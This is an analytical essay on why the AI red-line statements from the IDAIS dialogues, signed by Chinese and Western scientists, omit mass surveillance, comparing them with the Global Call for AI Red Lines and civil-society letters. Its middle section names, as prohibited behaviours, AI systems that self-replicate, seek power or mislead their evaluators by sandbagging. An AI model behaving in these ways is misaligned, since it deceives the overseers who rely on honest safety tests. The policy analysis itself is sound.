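# Why some AI red-line statements signed by Chinese scientists leave out mass surveillance

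## The statements, their authors and the question

Since 2023, scientists from China and from Western countries have held a series of meetings on the dangers of artificial intelligence, each ending in a joint statement. Some of these statements call for *red lines*, which are things that AI must never do or that nobody may ever use it for. The scientists' best-known list, from a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, covers self-replication, power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and deception, but not surveillance. Civil-society organisations often include mass surveillance and social scoring in their own lists.

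There are at least three possible explanations for why surveillance is missing from the scientists' list. The obvious guess is that somebody kept it off so that the Chinese participants could sign. The Chinese state watches its population closely, and advocacy groups such as the Human Rights Foundation (2026) object to any discussion of AI guardrails that ignores this. The guess may be right, but it combines two separate claims.

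### The scientists' dialogues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Four scientists convened the first meeting: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (FAR.AI, 2023), the research organisation FAR.AI ran the event with the Ditchley Foundation and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Russell founded at Berkeley.

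The Safe AI Forum, a US non-profit that grew out of FAR.AI, now runs the series and finds new partners for each meeting. It worked with the Berggruen Institute in Venice in September 2024, and with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory in Shanghai in July 2025, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the forum hosted a fifth dialogue in London in 2026 with an Oxford University research group. The Venice statement is about emergency preparedness, the Shanghai statement is about deceptive AI systems, and the London statement is about cyber and biological attacks. The list of red lines is in the earlier Beijing statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024),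 whose signatories described the list as non-exhaustive and promised to build on it.

These meetings are a form of *track II dialogue*, in which people from rival countries talk without officially representing their governments. In *International AI safety dialogues*, a manual for organisers of such events, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) explained that participants may have close contacts in government so long as everyone understands that they speak for themselves. They expected Chinese participants to have closer government ties than American ones, on average, and thought this might limit what the Chinese side could say. Fynn Heide later co-founded the Safe AI Forum.

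The Beijing meeting is a fair example of how close the state can be. The forum's partner there was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which Guest and colleagues describe as a quasi-government organisation funded by both the central government and the city. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that the scientists discussed research and possible regulation on the first day, which led to the consensus statement. On the second day, it says, they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, and the officials responded enthusiastically. Chinese officials were therefore one of the first audiences for the list. That is a reason to take seriously the obvious guess that someone trimmed the list to please them, though it falls well short of showing that anyone did.

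### The civil-society calls

No single body convenes the civil-society calls, which go back at least to the Universal Guidelines for AI of 2018, supported by hundreds of experts and dozens of organisations. The most relevant here is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) names a third co-leader, CHAI, the same Berkeley centre that helped to organise the first IDAIS meeting. All four IDAIS founders also signed the appeal. The two families of statement therefore come from overlapping circles rather than from separate camps of human-rights campaigners and safety scientists.

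The Global Call also has Chinese signatories, but it is a weaker counterexample to the obvious guess than it seems, because the text they signed does not list any red lines. It asks governments to agree on them by the end of 2026. Mass surveillance and social scoring appear as examples in the organisers' FAQ, which warns that its answers may not reflect every signatory's views.

### Two kinds of ban

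A *behaviour red line* bans something an AI system does, such as copying itself without permission, while a *use red line* bans something people do with AI. Russell and eight other members of an expert council set out the distinction in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*. Their example of a restriction on use is the EU AI Act, which limits how people may use AI-based video surveillance. Their example of a forbidden behaviour is an AI agent spying through a webcam, even to help with a legitimate request.

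Bans on capabilities and bans on uses have to be enforced differently. A regulator can test before release whether a system is able to copy itself, but not whether a police force will use it to watch a whole city, so that use can only be punished after it happens. Even so, lawmakers mostly ban uses. Schwab and colleagues examined 127 prohibitions in twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China, and classed 90 as bans on a use, 24 on a capability and 13 on an outcome.

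*Mass surveillance* is the monitoring of whole populations, or large parts of them, without individual suspicion. *Social scoring* is the rating of people on their general conduct, with consequences for how others treat them. Both are normally uses of AI, in which a government decides to watch or rate people and runs software to do it. A surveillance ban can be written as a behaviour red line, and the World Economic Forum group included one among its examples, but it covers only monitoring that is "unauthorized and improper". A government could claim that a state programme with a legal basis is neither. The IDAIS scientists could therefore have adopted a similar line without covering the kind of surveillance that people have in mind when they notice the gap.

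### Two claims that people run together

The obvious guess is that somebody decided to leave mass surveillance out, and that Chinese scientists would not have signed if the list had banned it. Either part of this guess can be true without the other.

| | Chinese scientists would have refused a list with a surveillance ban | Chinese scientists would have signed it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody left surveillance out on purpose | The drafters foresaw a refusal and avoided it | The drafters feared a refusal that would never have come, or cut the item for another reason, such as keeping to one subject |
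| Nobody decided to leave it out | The subject never came up, but a proposal to add it would have cost signatures | The subject never came up, and adding it would have cost nothing |

Readers can easily mistake evidence for one claim for evidence for the other. If a draft of the Beijing statement surfaced with a line on surveillance struck through, it would prove intention, but we still wouldn't know whether any Chinese scientist had objected or would have. If a Chinese signatory announced that he could never sign a surveillance ban, that would support dependence, at least in his case, without showing whether anybody in Beijing had thought of proposing one.

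Dependence also varies among Chinese scientists. A senior professor with an international reputation may feel free to sign a statement that the head of a state-funded institute would not. Losing a host institution could also prevent a meeting, even if most of the individual guests were willing.

### Three explanations

The obvious guess, called the *signature explanation* here, is that the drafters left surveillance out so that Chinese scientists could sign. If it is right, texts that ban surveillance should have no Chinese signatories, and comparable lists written without Chinese participants should include such a ban.

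Both tests need some care. A text without Chinese names may never have been offered to a Chinese scientist. A text with Chinese names counts against the explanation only to the extent that its signatories committed themselves to the ban, which is in doubt for the Global Call. The other test depends on which documents are comparable. Many documents on AI ethics in general condemn mass surveillance, but a general document can include any concern. The useful comparison is with lists that are also about extreme risks and had no Chinese signatures to lose. If those lists leave out surveillance too, the signature explanation loses most of its support. A neater version of this test would be to check what else the Western scientists who signed in Beijing have signed. If they left surveillance out only for their Chinese colleagues' sake, it should appear on lists they signed without those colleagues.

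According to the *subject explanation*, the lists omit surveillance because the meetings were about *catastrophic risk*, the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. On this view, the Beijing list omits a ban on mass surveillance for the same reason it omits a ban on biased hiring software. Lists of extreme risks should then omit surveillance whoever writes them. The IDAIS lists should also omit other serious harms that fall short of catastrophe, including those that no government minds condemning, such as the sexual exploitation of children. That last prediction is the most useful because the signature explanation gives no reason to expect it. If the scientists had included child safety and impersonation and left out only surveillance, the choice of subject could hardly explain the omission.

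The subject has no sharp boundary, however. A government able to watch everyone indefinitely might make itself impossible to remove, and some people would call that a catastrophe. The choice of subject also needs explaining. Guest and colleagues recommended a narrow scope because participants make more progress that way, which is an innocent reason. But an organiser might equally choose extinction because Chinese and American scientists can discuss it without embarrassment. In that case, the subject explanation would account for why surveillance was left out during drafting, but the signature explanation would account for why the scientists were invited to discuss extinction in the first place.

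According to the *caution explanation*, nobody proposed including surveillance because everyone expected it to cause trouble, whether or not it would have. The Western participants did not want to embarrass their hosts or waste two days on a quarrel, the Chinese participants did not want to be heard discussing it, and each person's silence made it easier for the next to stay silent. This explanation does not fit any row of the table, because many people decided privately to keep quiet but the group never decided to leave anything out.

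A sensitive topic can also be left out without nervousness or a veto, when people look for common ground. One documented case is *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which compared 44 policy and company documents from the two countries. The team found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy, where they rated the overlap "weak". They then left privacy out of their detailed analysis, which covered only the areas of agreement, as the most promising material for talks. Siddiqui works at the Safe AI Forum. The study cannot have influenced the Beijing list, since the team collected its documents a month after that meeting. Privacy is also a much broader subject than mass surveillance.

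If the caution explanation is right, no draft should contain a struck-out line about surveillance, and there should be no record of a refusal. Chinese scientists might also sign a text that mentions surveillance if somebody else had raised it and theirs was one name among hundreds. This would distinguish the caution explanation from a strict version of the signature explanation, which predicts that they would refuse to sign any text containing the ban. Otherwise the caution explanation is hard to test, because it mainly predicts that the drafts and records won't mention surveillance, and the subject explanation predicts the same.

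### What would settle the matter

Three kinds of evidence could settle whether anyone intended the omission. Successive drafts of the Beijing statement would show whether it ever included a surveillance item and when that item was removed. Minutes would show whether a participant raised surveillance and how others responded. If neither the drafts nor the minutes mentioned it, that would rule out an open decision to omit it during drafting, but the statement's subject or the participants' caution could still explain the omission. Only the participants could then say why they had kept quiet, and their accounts would be most useful if people from both sides, speaking separately, remembered the same thing.

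IDAIS publishes its final statements, the names of the signatories and short summaries of the meetings. It doesn't publish drafts or minutes, which is normal for this kind of event. Guest and colleagues advised organisers to adopt the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Even under that rule, a participant could disclose that the group had discussed surveillance and dropped it, as long as the account didn't reveal who had spoken.

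Even a complete archive would not settle whether Chinese scientists' signatures depended on leaving out mass surveillance, unless it happened to contain a refusal. The question is what they would have done with a different text, and the nearest available evidence is what they have done with other texts that organisers have asked them to sign.

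## What the texts say, line by line

The scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 wrote five red lines, most of them one sentence long. The list is so short that whether any of it could apply to a government's use of AI depends on single words.

### The five Beijing red lines

The first red line in the IDAIS statement rules out any AI system that can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". A system with that ability would cross the line even if it never used it. Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts as copying. Because the line requires assistance as well as approval, a company could not comply by giving a system standing permission to copy itself without human help.

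The line on power seeking covers actions rather than abilities. An AI system must not act to "unduly increase its power and influence", and the signatories did not define "unduly". The word "its" matters more, because it limits the ban to power that the system gains for itself. A ministry that uses AI to tighten its hold on a population is increasing the ministry's power, so the line does not cover it. If the line had banned undue increases in anyone's power, it would arguably have covered political surveillance.

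The line on weapons forbids systems that would "substantially increase the ability of actors" to design weapons of mass destruction, or that would violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. The danger here is a person who uses AI to help make a weapon. The signatories did not limit "actors" to terrorists or criminals, and the two conventions they cited are treaties between states. Taken literally, the line would stop an American or Chinese nuclear laboratory from using a capable model to design warheads. The signatories probably didn't mean to go that far, but they wrote no exemption for governments.

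The line on cyberattacks forbids systems that can carry out attacks "autonomously" and cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". It does not cover a hacker who directs the attack and uses AI as a tool. It also sets a low threshold for harm, since an attack can cause serious financial losses without killing anyone. This counts slightly against the explanation that the scientists kept to catastrophic risks.

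The line on deception is much narrower than its title, covering only systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they are able or likely to cross one of the other four lines. A chatbot that lies to the public or a forged video of a politician doesn't cross it. The purpose is to keep safety tests reliable. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*, a news report from September 2025, summarised this item as a ban on "sandbagging", which means deliberately underperforming on a test.

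### Who would have to obey

The five red lines are about AI systems, but only people and institutions can take on obligations. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, FAR.AI's summary of the meeting, described the list as a ban on developing systems that cross the lines, which puts the duty on developers. The statement's signatories also wanted developers to demonstrate that their systems would not cross the lines, for example through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs.

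Governments appear in the Beijing text mainly as regulators. The signatories asked them to register AI models and training runs above certain thresholds, so that each government could see the most advanced AI within its borders. They also proposed an international audit of each country's rules, with access to global markets dependent on passing it. The audit would have constrained governments, but it would have covered only the rules they impose on developers, and the signatories proposed no check on governments' own use of AI.

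The signatories called the March 2024 list "non-exhaustive" and planned to extend it, so the absence of surveillance doesn't show that they had rejected it as a red line. The omission would be stronger evidence of that if they met several more times and still did not add it.

### Whether the form of the list ruled surveillance out

One innocent explanation is that the Beijing list contains only behaviour red lines, while a ban on surveillance is normally a use red line. On this view, surveillance was outside the list's scope, just as a ban on getaway driving would be outside the scope of engineering standards for cars.

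The text does not fit this explanation well. The signatories opened by warning of unsafe "use" of AI as well as unsafe development, and they traced the risks to "misuse and loss of control". Misuse requires a person, and the weapons line covers that case because it is about an AI system helping someone else.

The weapons line can reasonably be classed as a rule for the system, because it limits what a system will do for anyone who asks. The expert group at the World Economic Forum (2025) took this view when it counted enabling the development of weapons of mass destruction among the behaviours that AI systems must avoid, and cited the Beijing statement as a similar idea. A defender of the explanation could cite this classification, but a drafter could restrict surveillance in the same way. "No AI system should substantially increase the ability of actors to monitor whole populations" would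 fit the Beijing format.

A red line against mass surveillance would have been much harder to apply. Help with a nerve agent involves specialised knowledge that testers can look for and developers can try to remove. Monitoring a population involves recognising faces, transcribing speech, translating and summarising, which all have many ordinary uses. The Beijing signatories wanted developers to supply proof, and no developer could prove that a system with those abilities would never contribute to surveillance. This gave the signatories a technical reason to prefer other red lines, but it can't have been decisive, because they included "unduly" increasing power, which is also hard to test for.

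The form of the list made it easy to leave surveillance out, but it didn't require the scientists to do so.

### The other four dialogues

The first dialogue, near Oxford in October 2023, came before the Beijing list. Its participants recommended "defining clear red lines" but didn't propose any. Their statement appears in IDAIS (2023) and in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. Under it, crossing a red line triggers an emergency shutdown in which the system and all its copies must be terminated. This suits dangerous behaviour better than dangerous use. If one police force used a general-purpose model to watch a city, terminating every copy would also cut off the hospitals and schools that relied on it.

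The Oxford signatories did consider human wrongdoing, mentioning "malicious or careless actors", misinformation, and terrorists who might use AI to develop weapons of mass destruction. They also warned that even *aligned* systems, which do what their designers intend, "could destabilize or disempower existing institutions". That is the most political sentence in the statement, but it is about institutions losing power, whereas mass surveillance usually gives them more. Governments appear in the statement as the ones who should monitor large data centres.

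The Venice meeting of September 2024 was the first chance to extend the Beijing list. Its participants worked on how to enforce the existing lines, according to FAR.AI's account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the signatories asked developers to show that their systems would not cross red lines "such as those defined" in Beijing. They proposed early-warning thresholds, which are capability levels at which a model is close to crossing a line and needs stricter checks. They left the list open by saying that scientists needed to build more consensus on risks and red lines, but they added nothing to it.

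The Venice statement goes further than the Beijing statement in one respect, calling for states to be able to check one another's claims about AI safety, such as declarations of large training runs. The word "privacy" appears only in a request for "privacy-preserving" verification methods, meaning inspection techniques that governments and companies would accept. The statement does not discuss how a state treats its own citizens.

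According to IDAIS's summary, participants at the Shanghai meeting of July 2025 asked for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from an organisation whose chief executive signed the statement, describes these as "behavioral" red lines and adds that much of the statement's content echoes earlier IDAIS statements. Neither account mentions surveillance. By then the restriction to behaviour was explicit, but the Shanghai meeting took place sixteen months after the Beijing one, so it is poor evidence of what the scientists had in mind when they wrote the original list.

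The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) includes the statement in English and in an official Chinese translation. The statement contains no red lines. For cyberattacks, the signatories proposed thresholds that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and noted that the delay need not be permanent. For biology, they wanted to limit the most dangerous capabilities to vetted users until better defences exist.

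The London statement leaves out government surveillance because it is limited to *non-state actors*. An IDAIS focus on the behaviour of machines can't explain the omission, since the statement deals almost entirely with people who misuse AI. The English footnote defines non-state actors as individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI. The Chinese footnote defines them as actors without government authorisation, whose motives may include ideology and money. The definitions differ on a private company that hacks on a ministry's orders. The English wording arguably covers the company because it is non-governmental, while the Chinese wording excludes it because it has authorisation.

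This is narrower than in Beijing, where the red line on weapons applied to "actors" of any kind. The change spares every government that has a hacking unit, including the American one, so it is not clearly a concession to China. A simpler explanation is that the signatories were asking states to recognise a "common threat" and work together against it, which states can agree to more easily when the threat comes from somebody else.

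The London signatories came close to the subject of surveillance when they asked AI companies to verify users' identities, watch for misuse and coordinate with law enforcement. They also asked for "appropriate safeguards for user privacy throughout" the monitoring of users, and the Chinese translation keeps this request. Chinese scientists were therefore willing to sign a sentence about the privacy of people being monitored, at least when companies were monitoring them to find criminals.

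None of the Oxford, Beijing, Venice or London texts restricts a government's surveillance of its own population. They also don't mention the sexual exploitation of children, discrimination or the impersonation of real people. These wider omissions are what we would expect if the statements' subject explains why surveillance is missing. If someone had removed items to keep Chinese signatures, it is hard to see why they would have removed child sexual abuse.

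### The signed text of the Global Call

The signed text of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is four short paragraphs long. It lists dangers that AI could make worse, including engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of children and mass unemployment, and ends the list with "systematic human rights violations". It does not mention surveillance or social scoring. People can sign it whether or not they think mass surveillance is a systematic violation of human rights.

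The demand that follows is also broad. Signatories want governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" against "universally unacceptable risks", and they want all advanced AI providers, the companies that supply AI, to be accountable to shared thresholds. A government that buys a system and uses it to monitor its own citizens is a user, and the text makes no separate demand on users.

This text could support a surveillance ban in one indirect way. The signatories asked for red lines that would "build upon and enforce existing global frameworks", and the organisers' FAQ lists UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which opposes mass surveillance and social scoring, among the existing norms. A strict reader could conclude that everyone who signed had asked for that recommendation to be enforced. But the signed text does not name UNESCO or any other framework, so a signatory who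 disagreed could easily deny having asked for this.

### The organisers' FAQ

The FAQ is far more specific. In it, the organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* give ten examples of possible red lines. Six are bans on uses:

- letting AI make nuclear launch decisions
- lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control
- mass surveillance and social scoring, which share one entry
- AI systems that pose as human beings
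- child sexual abuse material and the manipulation of minors
- superhuman persuasion on a large scale

The other four red lines ban behaviours. They cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, self-replication and systems that people lose control of and cannot shut down.

The organisers do not treat these examples as demands. They say the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines", and that scientists and diplomats will have to work out the definitions. They also don't claim in the FAQ to speak for every signatory, so signing the Global Call does not mean endorsing the surveillance example.

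Of the ten examples, the Beijing statement includes three of the four behaviours and none of the six uses. Surveillance is therefore one of six uses it leaves out, and governments would have had no objection to red lines on some of the others. In 2024, for example, the American and Chinese heads of state agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, an agreement the organisers cite in the FAQ.

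The nuclear example also weakens the simplest form of the subject explanation. Few uses of AI are closer to catastrophe than the control of nuclear weapons, yet the Beijing list omits it, so being potentially catastrophic was evidently not enough to get an item onto the list. Two criteria together fit the list better: an item had to be an extreme risk, and the scientists had to be able to express it as a limit on how developers build AI systems. Nuclear command fails the second criterion, child sexual abuse material fails the first, and mass surveillance arguably fails both. The division between uses and behaviours is somewhat arbitrary, though, since the organisers put an item called "cyber malicious use" under behaviours.

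The current FAQ refers to events in 2026, so the organisers have revised it since the launch, but surveillance was not a later addition. AFP's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN*, a news agency report on the launch of 22 September 2025, listed mass surveillance and social scoring among the possible red lines "according to those behind the campaign". In the same week, Transformer observed that the signed statement does not specify what the red lines should be. The reports are consistent because the examples came from the campaign, not from the signatories' text. They show that the campaign was publicly associated with a surveillance ban from its first day, but not whether the people who signed before the launch had seen the examples.

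Surveillance has a less prominent place in the organisers' account of what happened next. They held six workshops in five countries within six months, with representatives from the European Union, Britain, India, Japan and elsewhere, as well as researchers from AI companies in the United States and "the East". They report that the same six concerns came up every time:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
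- loss of control
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

This list also omits mass surveillance, and the organisers name no Chinese officials among the participants. The list is only the organisers' summary, and some participants may have raised surveillance at a workshop. Still, it suggests that surveillance can be left out of a discussion of red lines even when no Chinese government representative is present.

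The only concrete dispute over surveillance in the FAQ is an American one, between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War. The organisers write that Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the department and refused in early 2026 to drop the contract's limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The organisers did not present the surveillance example as a criticism of China, whatever the Chinese signatories made of it.

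### Civil-society texts with the ban in the body

Other campaigners have put surveillance or scoring in the text that people sign. The Public Voice, a civil-society coalition, published the Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in October 2018. The guidelines explicitly forbid national governments to keep a general-purpose score on their citizens or residents, which is close to the usual definition of social scoring. They also forbid secret profiling systems. This second rule is weaker than a ban on mass surveillance because it would not cover a city that openly films everybody.

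The Guidelines also require institutions to terminate an AI system if humans can no longer control it. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* uses this principle in its FAQ, but its organisers cite UNESCO on scoring and surveillance. The 2018 Guidelines show that one short text can cover both government scoring and loss of control over AI. However, they are a general charter of rights and duties, with rules on transparency, fairness and data quality, so they offer little guidance on what belongs on a list of catastrophic risks.

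Two open letters from 2021 deal with surveillance more directly. In June of that year, Access Now, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and other organisations called for a global ban on facial recognition and other remote biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance or discriminatory targeted surveillance. They argued that no technical or legal safeguards could make these technologies acceptable in public spaces, whether governments or companies used them. The proposed ban is a red line in the full sense, but it covers only biometrics, so a government could read everyone's messages without crossing it if it didn't identify anyone's face or voice.

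European Digital Rights, a network of digital-rights groups, and dozens of allied organisations sent the other letter to the European Commission in January 2021, before the Commission published its draft of the AI Act. They asked for red lines in the law, and their examples of uses to prohibit or restrict included biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and predictive policing. The Commission proposes EU laws, which can bind national police forces and public agencies once the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt them, so it was natural to ask for bans on government use.

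Neither letter includes self-replicating AI or weapons of mass destruction. The human-rights groups were writing about human rights, and nobody suspects them of leaving those topics out to please a government. A list can lack an important item simply because its writers were addressing a different subject.

### The texts side by side

In the table below, "body" means that the signed text calls for a ban or restriction, and "annex" means that the call appears only in accompanying material. If a text only names something as a risk, the entry is "absent". The entries for Shanghai describe the summaries by IDAIS and Concordia AI.

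| Text | Self-replication | Weapons of mass destruction | Cyberattacks | Mass surveillance | Social scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS Oxford, 2023 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| IDAIS Beijing, 2024 | Body | Body | Body | Absent | Absent |
| IDAIS Venice, 2024 | Body, by reference to Beijing | Body, by reference to Beijing | Body, by reference to Beijing | Absent | Absent |
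| IDAIS Shanghai, 2025 | Absent from summaries | Absent from summaries | Absent from summaries | Absent from summaries | Absent from summaries |
| IDAIS London, 2026 (Tsinghua University) | Absent | Body, biological misuse only | Body | Absent | Absent |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, 2025 | Annex | Annex | Annex | Annex | Annex |
| Universal Guidelines, 2018 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent, though secret profiling is in the body | Body, for national governments |
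| Open letter on biometric surveillance, June 2021 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Body, biometric only | Absent |
| European letter on the AI Act, January 2021 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Body, biometric only | Body |

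## Who signed which text

At least five of the Chinese scientists who signed the Beijing list in March 2024 also signed the Global Call, whose organisers give mass surveillance as an example of something to ban. The campaign's main page features four of them: the IDAIS founders Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang; Xue Lan, who directs Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance; and Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

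This overlap is the strongest evidence against the simple explanation that Chinese scientists refuse to sign any statement that includes a surveillance ban. How much it proves depends on how many people signed both kinds of statement and on what they agreed to when they signed.

### Counting the overlap

IDAIS lists 24 signatories for the Beijing statement. Thirteen worked in mainland China and eleven elsewhere, mostly in North America and Britain. Sorting them by workplace rather than nationality makes sense because the suspicion is about what people can safely sign while the Chinese state has power over their careers and institutions.

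The campaign's main page lists 4 of the 13 China-based signatories and 6 of the 11 others, but it shows only about sixty of the more than 300 prominent figures who the organisers say have signed. Global Call for AI Red Lines' much longer *Individual Signatories* also includes Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which raises the China-based count to 5 of 13. It also includes the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord and Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, which raises the other count to 8 of 11. Another version of IDAIS's list includes Conor McGurk, a co-founder of the Safe AI Forum, which would make the second figure 8 of 12. These counts are minimums, since the campaign may not have published every name.

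Five Chinese scientists signed the Global Call, which is enough to show that Chinese scientists do not, as a general rule, refuse to sign anything associated with a surveillance ban. However, the China-based signatories were only about half as likely as their colleagues to sign it, which could support a milder version of the signature explanation.

The gap is weak evidence because the numbers are small. If someone handed out thirteen signatures at random among the 24 people, the non-Chinese group would get eight or more about one time in ten. The two groups also differ in occupation as well as location. The Chinese group in Beijing included three company executives and an investor, while the other group was almost entirely academics and people from non-profits. The table shows how much the result depends on who is counted.

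| Way of counting | China-based | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Featured names on the campaign's main page | 4 of 13 | 6 of 11 |
| All published individual names | 5 of 13 | 8 of 11 |
| The same, without the executives and the investor | 5 of 9 | 8 of 11 |
| Everyone who signed, or who founded or runs an organisation that signed | 8 of 13 | 8 of 11 |

The last row gives the highest count for the Chinese side because it adds three people: Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of BAAI; Wang Zhongyuan, its director; and Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the AI company Z.ai. Their organisations signed the Global Call, but their names don't appear on it. An organisation's signature doesn't prove what each of its leaders thinks, so 5 of 13 is the better figure to quote.

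The other five China-based people who signed in Beijing have no visible connection to the Global Call: Fu Ying, Yang Yaodong of Peking University, Li Hang of ByteDance, Tian Tian of RealAI, and the investor Edward Tian. Any of them may have refused to sign it, but campaigns don't publish refusals, and it is just as possible that nobody asked them or that they ignored an email. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT and Fynn Heide of the Safe AI Forum also signed in Beijing but not the Global Call, and it would be unreasonable to infer from this that they favour mass surveillance.

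Some of the absentees may also have had other reasons not to sign. The Global Call asks governments to hold every advanced AI provider to shared limits. An executive at a large AI company might dislike that whatever the limits were. Fu Ying is a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, so of the five she fits the signature explanation best. But a retired diplomat might avoid any petition about what governments should agree on.

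### Chinese institutions on the Global Call

Four Chinese organisations signed the *Global Call*: BAAI, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), Z.ai and the Shanghai AI Research Institute. BAAI's signature matters most because BAAI was the state-funded partner for the Beijing meeting. If anyone left surveillance off the Beijing list to protect the host, they were protecting BAAI. Yet BAAI and its chairman both later endorsed the *Global Call* campaign, whose published examples included surveillance.

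Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, has close links to the scientists' dialogues. Zhang Peng signed the Beijing statement, and Tang Jie, whom the campaign lists as the company's founder, signed the Venice statement and the Global Call.

Two pairs of organisations with similar names can be confused when counting signatories. The Safe AI Fund signed the Global Call, but the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS and also abbreviates its name to SAIF, is not among the signatory organisations. Isabella Duan, a researcher at the Forum, signed as an individual. The Shanghai AI Research Institute is a different body from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a partner for the 2025 dialogue.

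Some of the mainland signatories are not eminent. Global Call for AI Red Lines also lists Xianyuan Zhan and Liang Zheng of Tsinghua, a professor at Guangzhou University, a teacher at Guizhou Normal University and the founder of a Beijing law firm. Yao's Turing Award may protect him from trouble over signing, but that doesn't explain why the teacher in Guizhou felt able to sign.

Some of the Chinese scientists' fellow signatories are also politically awkward for them. The campaign's launch announcement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025), names Yao among its most notable supporters and, a few lines later, Audrey Tang, "Taiwan's first Digital Minister". The director general of Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom group, signed as well. The Chinese scientists may not have known in advance who else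 would sign, but their names are still on the campaign's page, which its organisers have updated with events from 2026. This makes it harder to believe that the scientists or their employers check each petition for anything that might embarrass Beijing.

CGTN, the Chinese state's international broadcaster, also covered the campaign, publishing a story the next morning under the same headline as AFP's report on the launch. This shows that the appeal was an acceptable topic, but it doesn't show that the appeal's surveillance example was acceptable too.

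### What a signature commits someone to

People who sign the *Global Call* fill in a form to "endorse the call". The campaign reviews the submission and confirms it by email. Signatories endorse the short text, not the FAQ further down the same page.

The launch announcement is no more specific. In it, Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to "prohibit specific AI uses and behaviors" and warned of "systematic human rights abuses", but did not mention surveillance. A scientist who read the call and the announcement but not the FAQ could have signed without knowing that surveillance was among the examples.

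Yao's signature therefore has at least three possible explanations. He may want a ban on mass surveillance, he may be indifferent to the ban but willing to sign a text that includes it, or he may never have noticed it. Yi Zeng is the least likely of the five to have missed it, because he supplied a quotation for the website and his institute also signed. But his quotation is about the need for "unity of knowing and acting", and he did not mention surveillance.

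Even a signatory who had read the FAQ took little risk. All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, including China, had already adopted the recommendation that the FAQ cites. If an official had complained, the signatory could have replied that the Chinese government had itself agreed to the recommendation.

The two texts also differ in ways unrelated to surveillance. The Beijing statement came from two dozen people who met, agreed on the wording and presented it to Chinese officials the next day. The Global Call, released in New York eighteen months later, is a petition with hundreds of signatories, most of whom had no part in writing it. A person can easily be willing to join a petition but unwilling to propose the same thing in front of a minister, as the caution explanation predicts. The overlap in signatories is therefore good evidence that these scientists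 do not insist on avoiding surveillance bans, but much weaker evidence that they would have accepted a sixth red line in Beijing.

### Naming surveillance as a danger

Chinese scientists have signed warnings about the dangers of surveillance, but signing such a warning does not imply support for a ban.

The clearest example is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2023 academic article by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues that included "pervasive surveillance" among the harms AI could make easier, alongside automated warfare and mass manipulation. Its co-authors included Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan and Gao Qiqi. Gao, who was then at the East China University of Political Science and Law, signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai two years later.

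Co-authorship is a stronger commitment than signing a petition, since scientific journals expect every author to approve the whole article. The group posted a first version in October 2023, and *Science* published the final one in May 2024. In between, in March 2024, three of the four Chinese co-authors signed the Beijing meeting's list of red lines, which leaves out surveillance. They can't have left it out because they were unable to sign a text that used the word.

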